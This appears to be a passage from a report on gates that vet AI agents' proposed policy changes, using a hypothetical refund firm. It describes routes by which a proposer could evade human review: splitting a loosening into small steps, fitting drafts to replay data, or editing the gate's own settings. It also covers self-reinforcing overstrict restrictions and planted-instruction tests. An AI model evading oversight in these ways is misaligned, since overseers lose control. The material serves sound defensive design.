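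The position of the final check in the code also matters. The project behind TYPO3's design record already compared a hash of the reviewed request with the stored one, but it did so before the program claimed the request for processing, so the request could change between the two steps. Another screen in the same software made no comparison and could approve a request it had never displayed.

Wang's gate for agents' actions marks the nonce as used, updates any spending limits and writes a receipt in one transaction. A test of 4,800 uploads to a cloud storage service compared approvals prepared in advance with approvals requested at the last moment. With prepared approvals, 95% of the final checks finished within about 10 to 11 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a 29-hour wait. Wang also warns that two matching hashes can both be out of date. If the gate compares the draft with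 a day-old saved copy of the refund rule, the hashes can match even if the live rule has since changed. The gate has to read the live rule inside the transaction, and if it cannot, it should refuse the change or ask for a new review.

The receipt in Wang's gate may survive a crash even though the upload never happened, because the upload takes place in another company's system. A policy gate can avoid this problem if the firm keeps its live policy in the same database as its nonces and audit records, since one transaction can then cover all of them.

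### Four checks in a working system

Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes an open-source system that puts changes to risk settings through four checks. The name stands for "Know Your Agents". The software gives each AI agent a risk score from 0 to 100, using weights for factors such as the data it handles, and a higher weight means stricter treatment. A central service can recommend new weights to every organization that has chosen to receive them. Each recommendation must pass these checks in order:

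1. **Signature.** The software confirms that the recommendation carries a valid signature from a key that the organization trusts.
2. **Expiry.** It rejects a recommendation whose time limit has passed.
3. **Only-tighten rule.** It rejects any recommendation that would lower the weight in force.
4. **Operator approval.** It holds the recommendation until a person approves it, unless the organization has listed that setting for automatic updates.

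Quadri illustrates the sequence with an invented bank that uses an agent to screen loan applicants against the US sanctions list. Another bank has missed a match, and the central service recommends raising the relevant weight from 1.20 to 1.30. The first bank's software verifies the signature and the expiry time, confirms that 1.30 is not lower than the current value, and holds the change for the risk officer. When the officer approves it, the screening agent's risk score rises from 34 to 38.

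Because the automatic checks run first, the officer never has to consider a forged or expired recommendation. The checks also protect against different failures, so a thief who stole the central service's signing key could produce valid signatures and choose any expiry date, but still could not loosen an organization's settings. The thief could only make them too strict, and by default a person would have to approve even that. Automatic updates can change only recommendations still marked as pending, so they cannot overwrite an operator's decision.

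KYA checks a recommendation's expiry date when the software stores it. Quadri describes no second check at approval, so a recommendation that arrives on Monday and expires on Friday could apparently still take effect a month later. The only-tighten rule also lets platform administrators lower the default weights. The refund firm could not adopt that rule unchanged, because the rule would reject the $500 limit no matter how many people had signed it. The firm's gate has to use the comparison to decide which drafts need a person's approval.

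### Why every check must pass separately

Combining the checks into one risk score, and refusing a change only when the total is high, lets a good result on one check make up for a failure on another. Suppose the refund firm gives an invalid signature a weight of 0.45, an impact beyond the reviewer's authority 0.30 and an expired authorization 0.25, and refuses a change when the total reaches 0.6. A change with an invalid signature and no other failure would score 0.45 and would not be refused.

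| What is wrong with the change | Total | Combined score | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | 0.45 | Apply | Refuse |
| Impact beyond the reviewer's authority, and expired authorization | 0.55 | Apply | Refuse |
| Invalid signature and expired authorization | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse |

The combined score can approve a change with a forged signature if the change is small and submitted promptly. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) tested this score on file edits proposed by a coding agent, using the weights and threshold from an example in a software vendor's documentation. The score let through 56 of the 63 edits that should have been blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a person. Separate checks using the same detectors stopped every one of these edits, but only after Zabolotnii had improved the detectors on those same cases.

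Lowering the threshold can fix the score. Zabolotnii proves that, when each check gives a yes-or-no result, the two methods always agree if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Above that, a change that fails only the check with the smallest weight will pass. At 0.25 or below, any single failure causes refusal, so the weights no longer affect the decision. Keeping them only creates a risk that someone will later raise the threshold without realizing that changes that fail a check could then pass.

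*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) reached a similar result by listing every combination of verdicts from three controls. Of the 125 combinations, 98 included at least one objection. A combined score approved 48 of those 98 under the worst of 264 settings of its weights and threshold. The head of refunds can still use a combined score to decide which pending draft to read first, since that choice doesn't put anything into force.

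Using separate checks does not help with a fault that none of them detects. On new test cases written by an AI model that had not seen Zabolotnii's system, separate checks and the best-tuned score let through the same 35 of 79 faulty edits. Excluding faults that the checks were not meant to catch, 16 of 62 still passed.

### Why an edit sends the change back to the start

The check results apply only to the text that the gate tested. Besanson gives the example of a purchasing agent whose orders must pass several controls, one of which can correct bad data. In one case, the agent proposed an order worth 31.06, and the spending control approved it because it was below the cap of 35.54. The data control then replaced a wrong unit cost, which raised the order's value to 40.02, and the order went through above the cap.

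In one simulation, 239 of 10,164 decisions passed in this way and then broke a rule. Besanson had deliberately placed each cap between the old and new values, so the count shows that the fault can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. When the system repeated every control after the correction, no completed order broke a rule in any of 30 simulations.

A reviewer's edit can cause the same problem. Suppose the refund firm requires a second signature from the finance director for any change that could pay out more than $300,000 a week. The head of refunds likes the $500 draft but changes "more than a year" to "more than six months" before signing. Her edit raises the number of eligible requests from 400 to 700 a week, and the possible payout from $200,000 to $350,000. If the gate keeps the old estimate, the change takes effect with her signature alone.

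The gate should therefore treat her edit as a new draft, with a new hash and no signatures, and run every check again before asking her and the finance director to sign. Zabolotnii tested two versions of his rules on 18 test sequences. The version that carried old approvals and test results across such changes gave the required result in 13 sequences, while the version that required new ones did so in all 18.

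Automatic corrections need the same treatment, and the sequence in which they run can matter too. Besanson's system had one control that corrected prices and another that cut orders to fit the budget. Swapping the two controls changed the outcome in 86 of 243 test cases, because the budget control sometimes used a price that the other control then corrected. A policy gate can avoid this problem by never editing drafts. It rejects a faulty draft with a reason, and the proposer submits a corrected version.

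## Judging whether a change loosens the rules and how much it matters

Whether the $500 draft needs approval from the head of refunds depends on whether it allows anything new and how much damage that could do. A logical comparison of the old and new rules can show whether it allows anything new. The damage has to be estimated, and the gate should not accept the proposer's own estimate.

### Comparing two policies as sets of requests

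A policy *P* can be treated as the set of requests it allows, written A(*P*). In the refund firm, a request consists of the facts the rule depends on, such as the amount and the age of the customer's account. A new policy *N* tightens an old policy *O* if A(*N*) is a proper subset of A(*O*), meaning that *N* allows nothing new and refuses something that *O* allowed. *N* loosens *O* if it allows any request that *O* refused, even if it also refuses requests that *O* allowed.

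Nobody can list every possible request, so engineers translate both policies into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two searches needed, one in each direction.

| Does *N* allow a request that *O* refused? | Does *N* refuse a request that *O* allowed? | Result |
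|---|---|---|
| No | No | Same effect, different wording |
| No | Yes | Tightening |
| Yes | No | Loosening |
| Yes | Yes | Loosening, because the change does both |

Let *a* be the amount of a refund in whole dollars and *t* the age of the account in months. The old rule allows a refund if *a* ≤ 200. The draft also allows it if *a* ≤ 500 and *t* > 12. To find a newly allowed request, the solver looks for values that satisfy

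(*a* ≤ 200 or (*a* ≤ 500 and *t* > 12)) and *a* > 200.

It might return *a* = 201 and *t* = 13, a $201 refund on an account that is 13 months old. That single request proves the draft loosens the policy. The search in the other direction finds nothing because the draft still allows every refund of up to $200.

A mixed draft might lower the limit to $100 for accounts up to a year old and raise it to $300 for older ones. The first search might return a $250 refund on a two-year-old account, and the second a $150 refund on a three-month-old one. The draft needs a person's approval even if it would reduce the firm's total payouts, because nobody has approved automatic payments of $250. The gate could split the draft, putting the $100 limit for new accounts into effect while the $300 limit waits, because a policy that allows only what both versions allow can never loosen the old one. But if the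 proposer meant the two changes to balance each other, customers with new accounts would face the lower limit even if the head of refunds then rejected the higher one.

Commercial tools already make these comparisons. Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and *Cedar* (2024) explains that its designers restricted the language so that a solver can, in principle, always decide such questions. When two policies differ, the analysis returns a concrete request that one allows and the other denies. AWS offers a command-line tool that classifies a new set of Cedar policies as, for example, equivalent to the old set or more permissive. For AWS's own cloud permissions, *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a button that tests whether an edited policy grants new access and highlights the responsible statement. That check is optional and AWS charges for it,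 whereas a gate would run it on every draft.

A solver can also fail to return a result. In *CloudSec* (2023), one widely used solver hung when comparing two simple file-path policies, but another solved the problem. The gate therefore needs a time limit, after which it treats the draft as a loosening change and sends it to a person.

Many policy settings are numbers, and whether raising one tightens or loosens the policy depends on the setting. A lower refund limit is stricter, but so is a higher risk weight in KYA. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) handles this by defining which direction is tighter for each setting, such as a higher restriction level, a shorter session or a smaller set of network zones. A person should fix the list of directions in advance, where the proposer can't change it, and the gate should treat a change to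 any setting missing from it as loosening.

The comparison covers only the facts that the rule mentions. If engineers start counting account age from a customer's first visit instead of the first purchase, more people will qualify for $500 refunds although the rule's text is unchanged, and the solver will report no difference. The gate therefore also has to cover changes to the definitions and data behind a rule.

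### How often machine-written rules are wrong

The proposer's description of its draft is a poor substitute for this test, because language models often write access rules that differ from their instructions. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, asked Anthropic's Claude to turn 372 plain-language access requirements into executable rules. A single prompt produced a fully correct rule for 15.3% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% for a structured pipeline. The pipeline first extracted who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. It then checked those parts against the organization's list of valid terms, wrote the code, and repaired errors that automatic tests exposed.

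Much of the gap comes from requirements that neither method or only one method turned into a rule. The single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 requirements, and the pipeline for 206. On the 77 that both attempted, 74.0% of the single-prompt rules and 90.9% of the pipeline's were correct. These accuracy figures matter more for a gate, because it checks only the rules that get drafted. They suggest that between 9% and 26% of those drafts would contain a fault.

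Even those rates may be too high. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy counted a rule as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed tests, but the pipeline wrote the tests from its own reading of the requirement, so a misreading could produce both a wrong rule and a wrong test that the rule would pass. Many of the errors they describe also loosen access, such as when a model drops a phrase like "for their team" or turns "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The single prompt produced a working prohibition for only three of the eight requirements that forbade something, while the pipeline did so for seven.

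A stricter test is whether the generated policy allows exactly the same requests as a trusted reference. In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 200 cases. Direct generation matched the reference in 132, and their system matched it in 178 using the same model. In their system, a person or a model approves the requirement in small pieces, and a solver checks the finished policy against the approved pieces. The solver cannot correct a requirement that the reviewer misunderstood.

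People also write faulty rules. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public software projects and found that 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies, depending on the policy language, failed that language's validation tool. Nearly all the policies their AI system wrote passed after automatic repair. Those policies gave the expected answer on between 76.3% and 99.6% of test requests, which separate models had derived from each project's code and documentation. Some of the expected answers were wrong, so the range is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a policy can pass every format check and still make wrong decisions.

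Asking a second language model whether a draft loosens the rules would be a weak safeguard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, showed models real cloud policies and asked whether each policy would allow particular requests. Half the requests should have been allowed, so guessing would score 50%. The reasoning models they tested scored between 59.1% and 67.9%. Newer models probably do better, but a solver can prove its answer.

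The solver's output also helps the reviewer. In a user study in the same paper, participants reviewed policy changes with and without a readable description of the requests each change affected. On the hardest task, the description raised their accuracy from 39% to 93%. The head of refunds should therefore see "newly allows refunds of $201 to $500 for accounts over a year old" beside the edited code.

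### Whether tightening changes may apply themselves

Antahkarana is also built on distrust of the proposer. As Soni describes it, the proposer can change only policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category. The draft format cannot even refer to the tests and software that judge drafts. A fixed ordering of policies from looser to stricter determines whether a draft loosens or tightens the rules, regardless of what the proposer claims. Every draft then goes through the same tests, including 500 cases, 432 of which are attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions. A tightening change takes effect once it passes, but a loosening change also needs a person's approval.

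The proposer also has to predict how its draft would change decisions on a set of recorded cases. Antahkarana measures the actual effect and closes the draft if the prediction was wrong. This catches a fault that a direction test would miss. For example, a draft meant to block one fraud ring might also block a tenth of all customers. Such a draft still tightens the rules, but the error shows that the proposer misunderstood its effect.

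Soni gives one example of a change that was applied automatically. Antahkarana scores each action for novelty and risk and issues a notice when the score passes a cutoff. After several near misses, the proposer drafted a change lowering the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.59, so that an action scoring 0.70 would now trigger a notice. The draft passed every stage and took effect. Moving the cutoff back to 0.80 would have required a person. The tests all come from the project's own suite, and a single adopted change can't show how often such changes turn out well.

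By contrast, KYA, whose four checks include operator approval, requires a person to approve even tightening changes by default. Quadri quotes a rule from the software's documentation, "Never auto-tune", and warns of a feedback loop in which one false alarm "silently weakens the governance model." That warning is hard to reconcile with KYA's only-tighten rule, which stops automatic updates from lowering a weight. Repeated false alarms would more likely push the weights up until the system blocked ordinary work.

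Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, defend automatic tightening by arguing that a wrongly blocked action is easier to correct than a wrongly allowed one. A person can review a blocked payment and release it later, but cannot recall stolen data or a fraudulent payment that has settled. They also oppose letting software relax a rule once a problem seems to be over, since an attacker could learn to trigger the relaxation. Their design, RiskGate, can therefore only tighten its thresholds or stop the agent. They acknowledge that it cannot correct itself when it is too strict.

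The paper also describes how such strictness can reinforce itself. When the system has little data about a group of customers, it sets stricter thresholds for them. It then blocks more of their requests, counts the blocks as further anomalies and keeps the thresholds strict. In a worked example with assumed figures, the system ends up blocking 22.6% of a minority group's requests and 12.0% of everyone else's, even though no individual decision breaks a rule. The paper contains no measurements from a running system, but the mechanism is plausible wherever software learns from its own refusals.

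A mistaken refusal is also not always reversible. Mostofa and colleagues point out that wrongly denying access can have serious consequences in health care, where a clinician may need a record immediately. A protective change can also cause an outage, as one did at Cloudflare in December 2025.

People also do not always notice when rules are too strict. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that relaxed its identity checks for some customers. While the new policy awaited human sign-off, an AI agent kept applying the old one and demanded extra checks from people who no longer needed them. The system's monitoring missed the problem, and internal auditors found it. A delayed loosening change caused this problem, but a mistaken tightening change could go unnoticed in the same way.

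A tightening change can even disable a safeguard. Suppose a draft stops the firm's fraud monitor from reading payment logs. The subset test classifies the draft as tightening because it only removes a permission. AutoCedar offers a remedy that Vatsa and colleagues call a floor, a set of requests that every acceptable policy must allow. The refund firm could write floors for the monitor's access to the logs, for refunds on recalled products and for staff access to held requests. The solver would check each draft against these floors, and a tightening change that blocked any request in them would need human authorization.

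As a compromise, Goujon's *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* lets one of two designated officers order a restriction at once and notify others afterward. The officer may use only controls that the signed policy already provides, such as lowering a ceiling or revoking a permission. The restriction later goes through the ordinary two-signature process, and the organization tracks its effect on availability. This would have helped the refund firm with the photograph fraud on Friday night only if an officer had been on call.

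The number of changes also matters. If the head of refunds had to approve all 70 weekly tightening drafts, her queue would grow from 30 to 100. If they all took effect automatically and 5% were wrong, the firm would add three or four mistaken restrictions every week. This firm would do better to let a tightening change take effect automatically if it stays within every floor and blocks few legitimate requests in a trial on past data, and to hold the rest. KYA's default suits organizations that receive few changes, or those, such as hospitals, where a wrong refusal can do lasting harm.

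Automatic restrictions should also expire. Removing one loosens the rules, so without an expiry date a mistaken restriction stays in force until somebody approves its removal. Expiry must restore only what a person had previously authorized. A fraud ring could still wait for the old rule to return, which is a reason to alert the head of refunds a few days before the restriction expires and let her make it permanent.

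### Replaying past requests

A solver can prove that a draft policy allows a new kind of request, but it can't predict how often anyone will make it. Replay supplies that information by running recorded requests through the current and proposed policies and reporting every decision that differs. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a service that does this with access attempts from the previous 90 days. Uber builds two local copies of its authorization engine, one for each set of policies, so the proposed rules never reach a live system during the test.

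At the refund firm, a replay of 90 days would show about 5,140 requests that went to staff and that the $500 draft would pay automatically. It could also compare those payments with the staff's decisions. Suppose the staff had refused 260 of the requests as fraudulent, averaging $400 each. The draft would have paid out $104,000 on those requests over the 90 days, or about $8,000 a week. The head of refunds can weigh that loss against the staff time the draft would free. A replay of a draft that tightens the rules works the same way, except that the cases that matter are the honest customers it would have turned away.

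The $8,000 figure assumes that fraudsters keep behaving as they do now. Once they learn that nobody reviews a $450 request on an old account, they will make more of them. The gate should therefore show the reviewer both the replay result and the highest plausible loss, which is $200,000 a week for this draft. It should use the higher figure to decide whether the change needs human approval.

A replay can also miss requests because its sample is small. According to Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access*, the command replays only the most recent 1,000 log entries from the 90-day period. A busy service can produce that many in minutes, so a replay on a Tuesday morning might include no weekend traffic or end-of-month payments. Even a full 90 days of logs may not include rare but important requests, such as emergency access to a locked account. Floors help because the solver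 checks them whether or not anyone has recently made such a request.

If the proposer can read the logs used for the replay, it can run the replay itself and submit the result as its prediction. The prediction will then be accurate even if the proposer has merely fitted its draft to those cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends freezing a proposed change before testing it on data not used to design it. If the proposer revises its draft after seeing the results, the new version needs another fresh sample. For the refund firm, the simplest method is to hide the latest two weeks of requests from the proposer and use them for the gate's replay.

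### Building an impact score

Direction alone would send a $1 increase and a $300 increase to the same queue. To tell them apart, the gate needs a score for the harm that each draft could do if it turned out to be a mistake. Four quantities determine that harm:

- *n*, the reach: how many requests a week the change affects
- *c*, the severity: the cost of one wrong decision
- *u*, the irreversible share: the fraction of that cost that the firm could not recover
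- *T*, the time to detection: the weeks until someone notices and stops the harm

Impact is then *n* × *c* × *u* × *T*. Multiplication fits because the loss is proportional to each quantity, so halving either the time to detection or the reach halves the loss.

| Draft | *n* | *c* | *u* | *T* | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay refunds of up to $500 in cash | 400 | $500 | 100% | 10 | $2,000,000 |
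| Pay the same refunds as store credit | 400 | $500 | 20% | 2 | $80,000 |
| Send every request with a photograph to staff | 1,680 | $10 | 100% | 1 | $16,800 |

The first two drafts could each release $200,000 a week, so the firm's weekly cap treats them alike. Their fuller scores differ by a factor of 25, because the firm can cancel unspent credit and would notice the abuse sooner. The third draft only tightens the policy, but the same formula measures the staff time the draft would waste if the suspicion of fraud were mistaken.

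The irreversible share has to describe the actions that the rule permits. Anyone can restore a rule in seconds, so a score based on the rule alone would make every change look harmless. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensable (the organization can make up for the harm in another way) and irreversible. The same uncertainty can require only monitoring for a reversible action but escalation to a person for one that is not. An organization without good figures for *u* could start by assigning a percentage to each class.

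Time to detection is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and past incidents provide the best evidence. If there are none, the gate can use the time until the next scheduled audit. KYA scores agents in a similar way, giving an input source of unknown type more weight than one declared as external. A low default for missing information would reward a proposer for leaving fields blank.

When a draft contains several edits or could cause several kinds of harm, the gate has to combine the results. It should add harms that can occur together and count overlapping ones once. If one edit exposes the firm to $60,000 of extra refunds on shoes and another to $90,000 on coats, the total is $150,000. But suppose one edit covers anyone who has been a customer for more than a year, and another covers loyalty program members, all of whom meet that condition. Adding the two figures would count the members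 twice, so the gate should use the larger figure because the first group contains the second. For partial overlaps, the gate can count the requests that the combined draft newly allows.

KYA makes the same choice separately for each factor in its risk scores for agents. An agent that handles internal, confidential and medical data gets only the score for medical data, the most sensitive type, because that alone makes it high-risk. Running code and opening a command shell are separate powers, so KYA adds their scores. It then multiplies the total for certain combinations. For instance, it multiplies the score by 1.5 if an agent can run code and accepts text from users, because an attacker could use the text to control the code. In a trial on six example agents, these multipliers moved two into a higher risk category.

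Quadri derived the weights from published guidance, attack tests and expert judgment, and does not present them as optimal. KYA also caps the total at 100, a limit that a monetary estimate would not need. Once an agent reaches 100, further dangers don't change its score. This is acceptable for deciding whether someone should review the agent, but it hides the difference between serious and catastrophic risk.

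Harms that the firm cannot sensibly express in money need their own scales. A draft might save $40,000 a week while exposing customers' addresses to every agent. The gate should score the financial and privacy effects separately and act on whichever is worse relative to its threshold. Averaging them would let a small financial effect hide a large privacy one, the same fault that combined scores showed in the gate's other checks.

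### Counting small steps together

Scoring each draft separately can still miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose the refund firm sends a change to a person for approval if it could release more than $50,000 a week, and the proposer raises the limit from $200 to $500 in 15 steps of $20. If the 400 weekly requests are spread evenly over that range, each step affects about 27 of them and releases at most $13,300 a week, which is below the threshold. After the last step, the agents can pay the full $200,000 a week without any person having approved the change.

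A proposer can loosen the rules through many small changes without intending to. A program that looks for modest improvements will make many small changes, much as the staff in Saxena's account relaxed a payment system one reasonable step at a time. Financial criminals deliberately split large transfers into small ones. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, which look normal individually but together avoid a reporting limit.

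The remedy is to compare each draft with the last version of the policy that a person reviewed, as well as with the version now in force. In the example, the last reviewed version set the limit at $200. The sixth step would raise it to $320, and the agents could then pay 160 more requests a week than a person had approved, worth up to $51,200. Although that draft adds only $20 to the limit, the gate sends it to the head of refunds, who should see the whole increase from $200.

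Lonkar builds this distinction into a general method for systems that update themselves. A new version has to improve on the current one in at least one chosen respect. On capabilities the organization wants to protect, however, it is compared with a fixed, numbered reference version, because a series of local improvements can hide a decline from an earlier standard. Replacing the reference requires a separate test of the new one against the old. If each new reference may be 2 percentage points worse than the last, ten replacements could still add up to a 20-point loss, so Lonkar also derives a limit on the total loss across replacements. The method has not been tried on a working agent.

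Comparing against a reference also catches drafts that are dangerous only in combination. One draft might let customers change the bank account for a refund without confirming their identity, which matters little while refunds are capped at $200. Another might raise the cap to $500. Someone who took over a customer's account could then collect $500 at a time, a loss that would not appear in either draft's score if they were scored separately. The gate has to estimate the impact of the whole resulting policy against the reference, including changes from every proposer. Otherwise, two programs could each use up the full allowance.

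The reference should move only when a person approves the cumulative difference. If the head of refunds signs an unrelated change to the gift-card rules, her signature does not cover six earlier increases in the refund limit. If the gate reset its count at every signature, the proposer could start again from zero each time she approved something harmless. The gate should therefore keep a separate count for each permission and reset it only when she has seen and signed the total for that permission.

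## Setting the thresholds for human authorization

Once the gate can score a draft's impact, the refund firm has to decide how high the score must be before a person sees the draft. The head of refunds will spend her week on trivial changes if the threshold is too low, and damaging changes will take effect without her if it is too high. The right level depends on what a review costs and how much loss it prevents.

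### When a review is worth its cost

Six estimates are enough for a first calculation:

- *p*, the chance that the change is wrong
- *q*, the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong change
- *L*, the loss if a wrong change takes effect
- *c*, the cost of the review itself
- *d*, the cost of each day's delay
- *T*, the number of days the change waits

The impact score supplies *L*, although *c* and *T* have different meanings here than in the formula for that score. A review prevents a loss only when the change is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it saves *p* × *q* × *L* on average. It is worth its cost when

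*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + *d* × *T*.

Dividing both sides by *p* × *q* gives the threshold, which is the smallest loss that justifies a review.

Suppose 5% of the proposer's loosening drafts are wrong and the head of refunds catches 70% of those. A review takes $150 of her time, each day of delay costs $300, and she answers within a day. The total cost of a review is $450 and *p* × *q* is 0.035, so the threshold is about $12,900. If she caught only 14% of wrong drafts, the threshold would be about $64,000.

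| Share of drafts that are wrong | Threshold if she catches 70% | Threshold if she catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $64,000 | $321,000 |
| 5% | $12,900 | $64,000 |
| 15% | $4,300 | $21,000 |

The 5% figure may be optimistic, since Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's tests suggested fault rates of 9% to 26%, though many faults would do little harm. A firm can start with a cautious figure and replace it as it gathers results from its own drafts.

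The cost of delay varies even more than the error rate. For the draft that would have stopped the photograph fraud, *d* is $45,600, which raises the threshold to about $1.3 million, far above the draft's score of $16,800. A single threshold therefore suits only ordinary loosening changes, whose delay costs are modest and similar, and urgent restrictions need a separate rule.

The formula also leaves out the cost of good changes that the reviewer refuses. Suppose she refuses 5% of good drafts, and each mistake costs the firm $16,000 in lost savings before someone proposes the change again. That adds 0.95 × 0.05 × $16,000, or $760, to the average cost of a review and raises the threshold from $12,900 to about $34,600. Few firms know how often their reviewers wrongly refuse a change, because nobody sees how a refused change would have worked. A firm can roughly estimate the rate by asking a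 second person to reconsider a sample of refusals.

### Why a weak reviewer calls for better review

When the threshold rises from $12,900 to $64,000 because the reviewer is careless, the firm may do better to improve the review than to let more changes through. A draft that could cost the firm $50,000 causes an average loss of $2,500 if it takes effect without review. A reviewer who catches 14% of wrong drafts prevents $350 of that loss, but her review costs $450. A reviewer who catches 70% prevents $1,750 for the same $450. To get that better review, the firm could spend up to another $1,300 on each such draft, on more reading time or a better-qualified reviewer, and still do better than with no review.

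For the most serious changes, even a weak review is worth its cost. The $500 draft could lose $2 million, so a reviewer who catches 14% of wrong drafts prevents an average loss of $14,000, and her review costs $450. Raising her catch rate to 70% would prevent a further $56,000 on average for each draft of this size. The firm should therefore keep the review and improve it.

The formula compares only two options, reviewing a change and applying it automatically, but a firm can also keep the old policy. If nobody can judge a $50,000 draft properly, the firm should apply it only if the expected benefit exceeds the $2,500 average loss.

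The threshold also affects *q*. If the firm lowers the threshold, the head of refunds gets more drafts and has less time for each, so she is likely to miss more of the dangerous ones. The firm should measure her catch rate again after any change to the threshold.

### From one threshold to four tiers

A second reviewer helps only with the wrong changes that the first one missed. If *r* is the chance of catching such a change, the second review is worth its cost when *p* × (1 − *q*) × *r* × *L* exceeds that cost. If the second review also costs $450, including another day's delay, and the finance director catches 70% of what the head of refunds missed, the threshold for a second signature is about $43,000. But he is likely to trust her signature and overlook the same things. If he catches only 20%, the threshold rises to $150,000. A second reviewer who has different expertise and records a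 decision before seeing the first reviewer's is worth more than one who is a close colleague of the first.

The gate should block some changes no matter how many people sign. Average losses are a poor guide when one mistake could bankrupt the firm, because it would not survive to benefit from the average. The firm might therefore limit the possible loss from any change to $5 million, the most it could absorb. It should also refuse any draft that would alter the gate's own settings, whatever the score. People can still make such changes, but they have to propose them themselves and get the firm's ordinary engineering and management approvals.

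After rounding the lowest threshold down to $10,000, the firm has four tiers:

| Tier | Impact score | What the gate does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Up to $10,000 | Applies the change once every check passes, and logs it | Raise the limit for store-credit refunds from $200 to $220: about $2,400 |
| One reviewer | $10,000 to $150,000 | Waits for the head of refunds | Raise the limit for store-credit refunds to $500: $80,000 |
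| Two reviewers | $150,000 to $5 million | Waits for her and the finance director | Raise the limit for cash refunds to $500: $2 million |
| Never by this route | Above $5 million, or any change to the gate's settings | Refuses without asking a reviewer | Add the proposer to the list of reviewers |

These tiers are stricter than the firm's earlier caps on weekly payouts, under which the head of refunds could approve the $500 cash limit alone. They also send her almost every increase in the cash limit. Even a $4 increase scores about $10,900, because abuse of cash refunds goes unnoticed for ten weeks. If the firm audited cash refunds well enough to find abuse within one week, increases of up to $32 would fall in the automatic tier, and she would have fewer to review without the firm accepting a larger loss.

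*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, describes a similar way to sort agents' actions. Its "approval gate" first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The sequence also suits policy changes, because unfamiliar kinds of change go to a reviewer by default. The paper presents the gate as a design and does not test where the boundaries should lie.

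Singapore's official guidance comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, describes two documents. Under the MAS guidelines on AI risk management, financial institutions should apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A separate framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, covers how institutions can authorize and record AI agents' actions and escalate them to a person. Pan mentions no numerical thresholds.

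Pan advises weighing customer impact, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, and requiring a stated purpose for each checkpoint. He cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while the AI model's usage fees made up 20% to 25%. That estimate concerns an agent's everyday work, which is reviewed far more often than rule changes are, but it shows how large *c* can become in total.

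### Numerical thresholds in European banking law

European banking law contains a tiered system with exact numbers. A bank must hold capital in proportion to its risk-weighted exposure, which is the value of its loans and other credit, adjusted for risk. Some banks have permission to estimate that risk with their own models. If a bank changes a model so that the same loans appear safer, it can hold less capital, so the change resembles loosening a policy.

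The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts these changes by how far they reduce risk-weighted exposure:

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole bank's exposure for credit risk by 1.5% or more | Obtain permission first |
| Cuts the exposure covered by one rating system by 15% or more | Obtain permission first |
| Cuts the exposure covered by one rating system by at least 5%, but meets neither test above | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
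| Anything smaller | Report it afterward, at least once a year |

The regulation also lists kinds of change that need permission or advance notice whatever their numerical effect.

The two percentage tests for permission catch different changes. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, and its model for small-business loans covers €8 billion of it. A change that cuts the €8 billion by 16% lowers the bank's total by only 1.28%, but it needs permission because it exceeds 15% of the model's own exposure. If the mortgage model covers €40 billion, a 4% cut is too small to require even advance notice under the 5% test, but it needs permission because it lowers the bank's total by 1.6%. The refund firm could likewise add a relative test to its dollar thresholds. A draft that doubled payouts under a small gift-card rule might score only $3,000, but such a large change to one rule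 deserves review.

Several other provisions of the regulation also suit a policy gate. The bank has to measure a change's effect on a fixed set of loans at one point in time, so growth or a shift in the loan book cannot hide it. It may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if it is unsure which category applies, it must choose the most serious. If it does not implement an approved change on the date given in the permission, it has to apply for new permission.

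The percentage tests count only decreases in exposure, so they can miss a faulty change that makes a bank hold too much capital. The regulation's recitals explain why the tests use percentages, but not why the figures are 1.5, 15 and 5. The tests are therefore a precedent for how to structure a threshold, but a firm should not copy their numbers.

After these technical rules had been in use for twelve years, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts them for the Commission, proposed a revision in March 2026. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reports that the number of material changes needing approval had strained supervisors and delayed improvements to banks' models. Banks' requests had also taken time that supervisors needed to investigate their own concerns. A threshold that is too low can therefore weaken oversight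 as well as delay changes.

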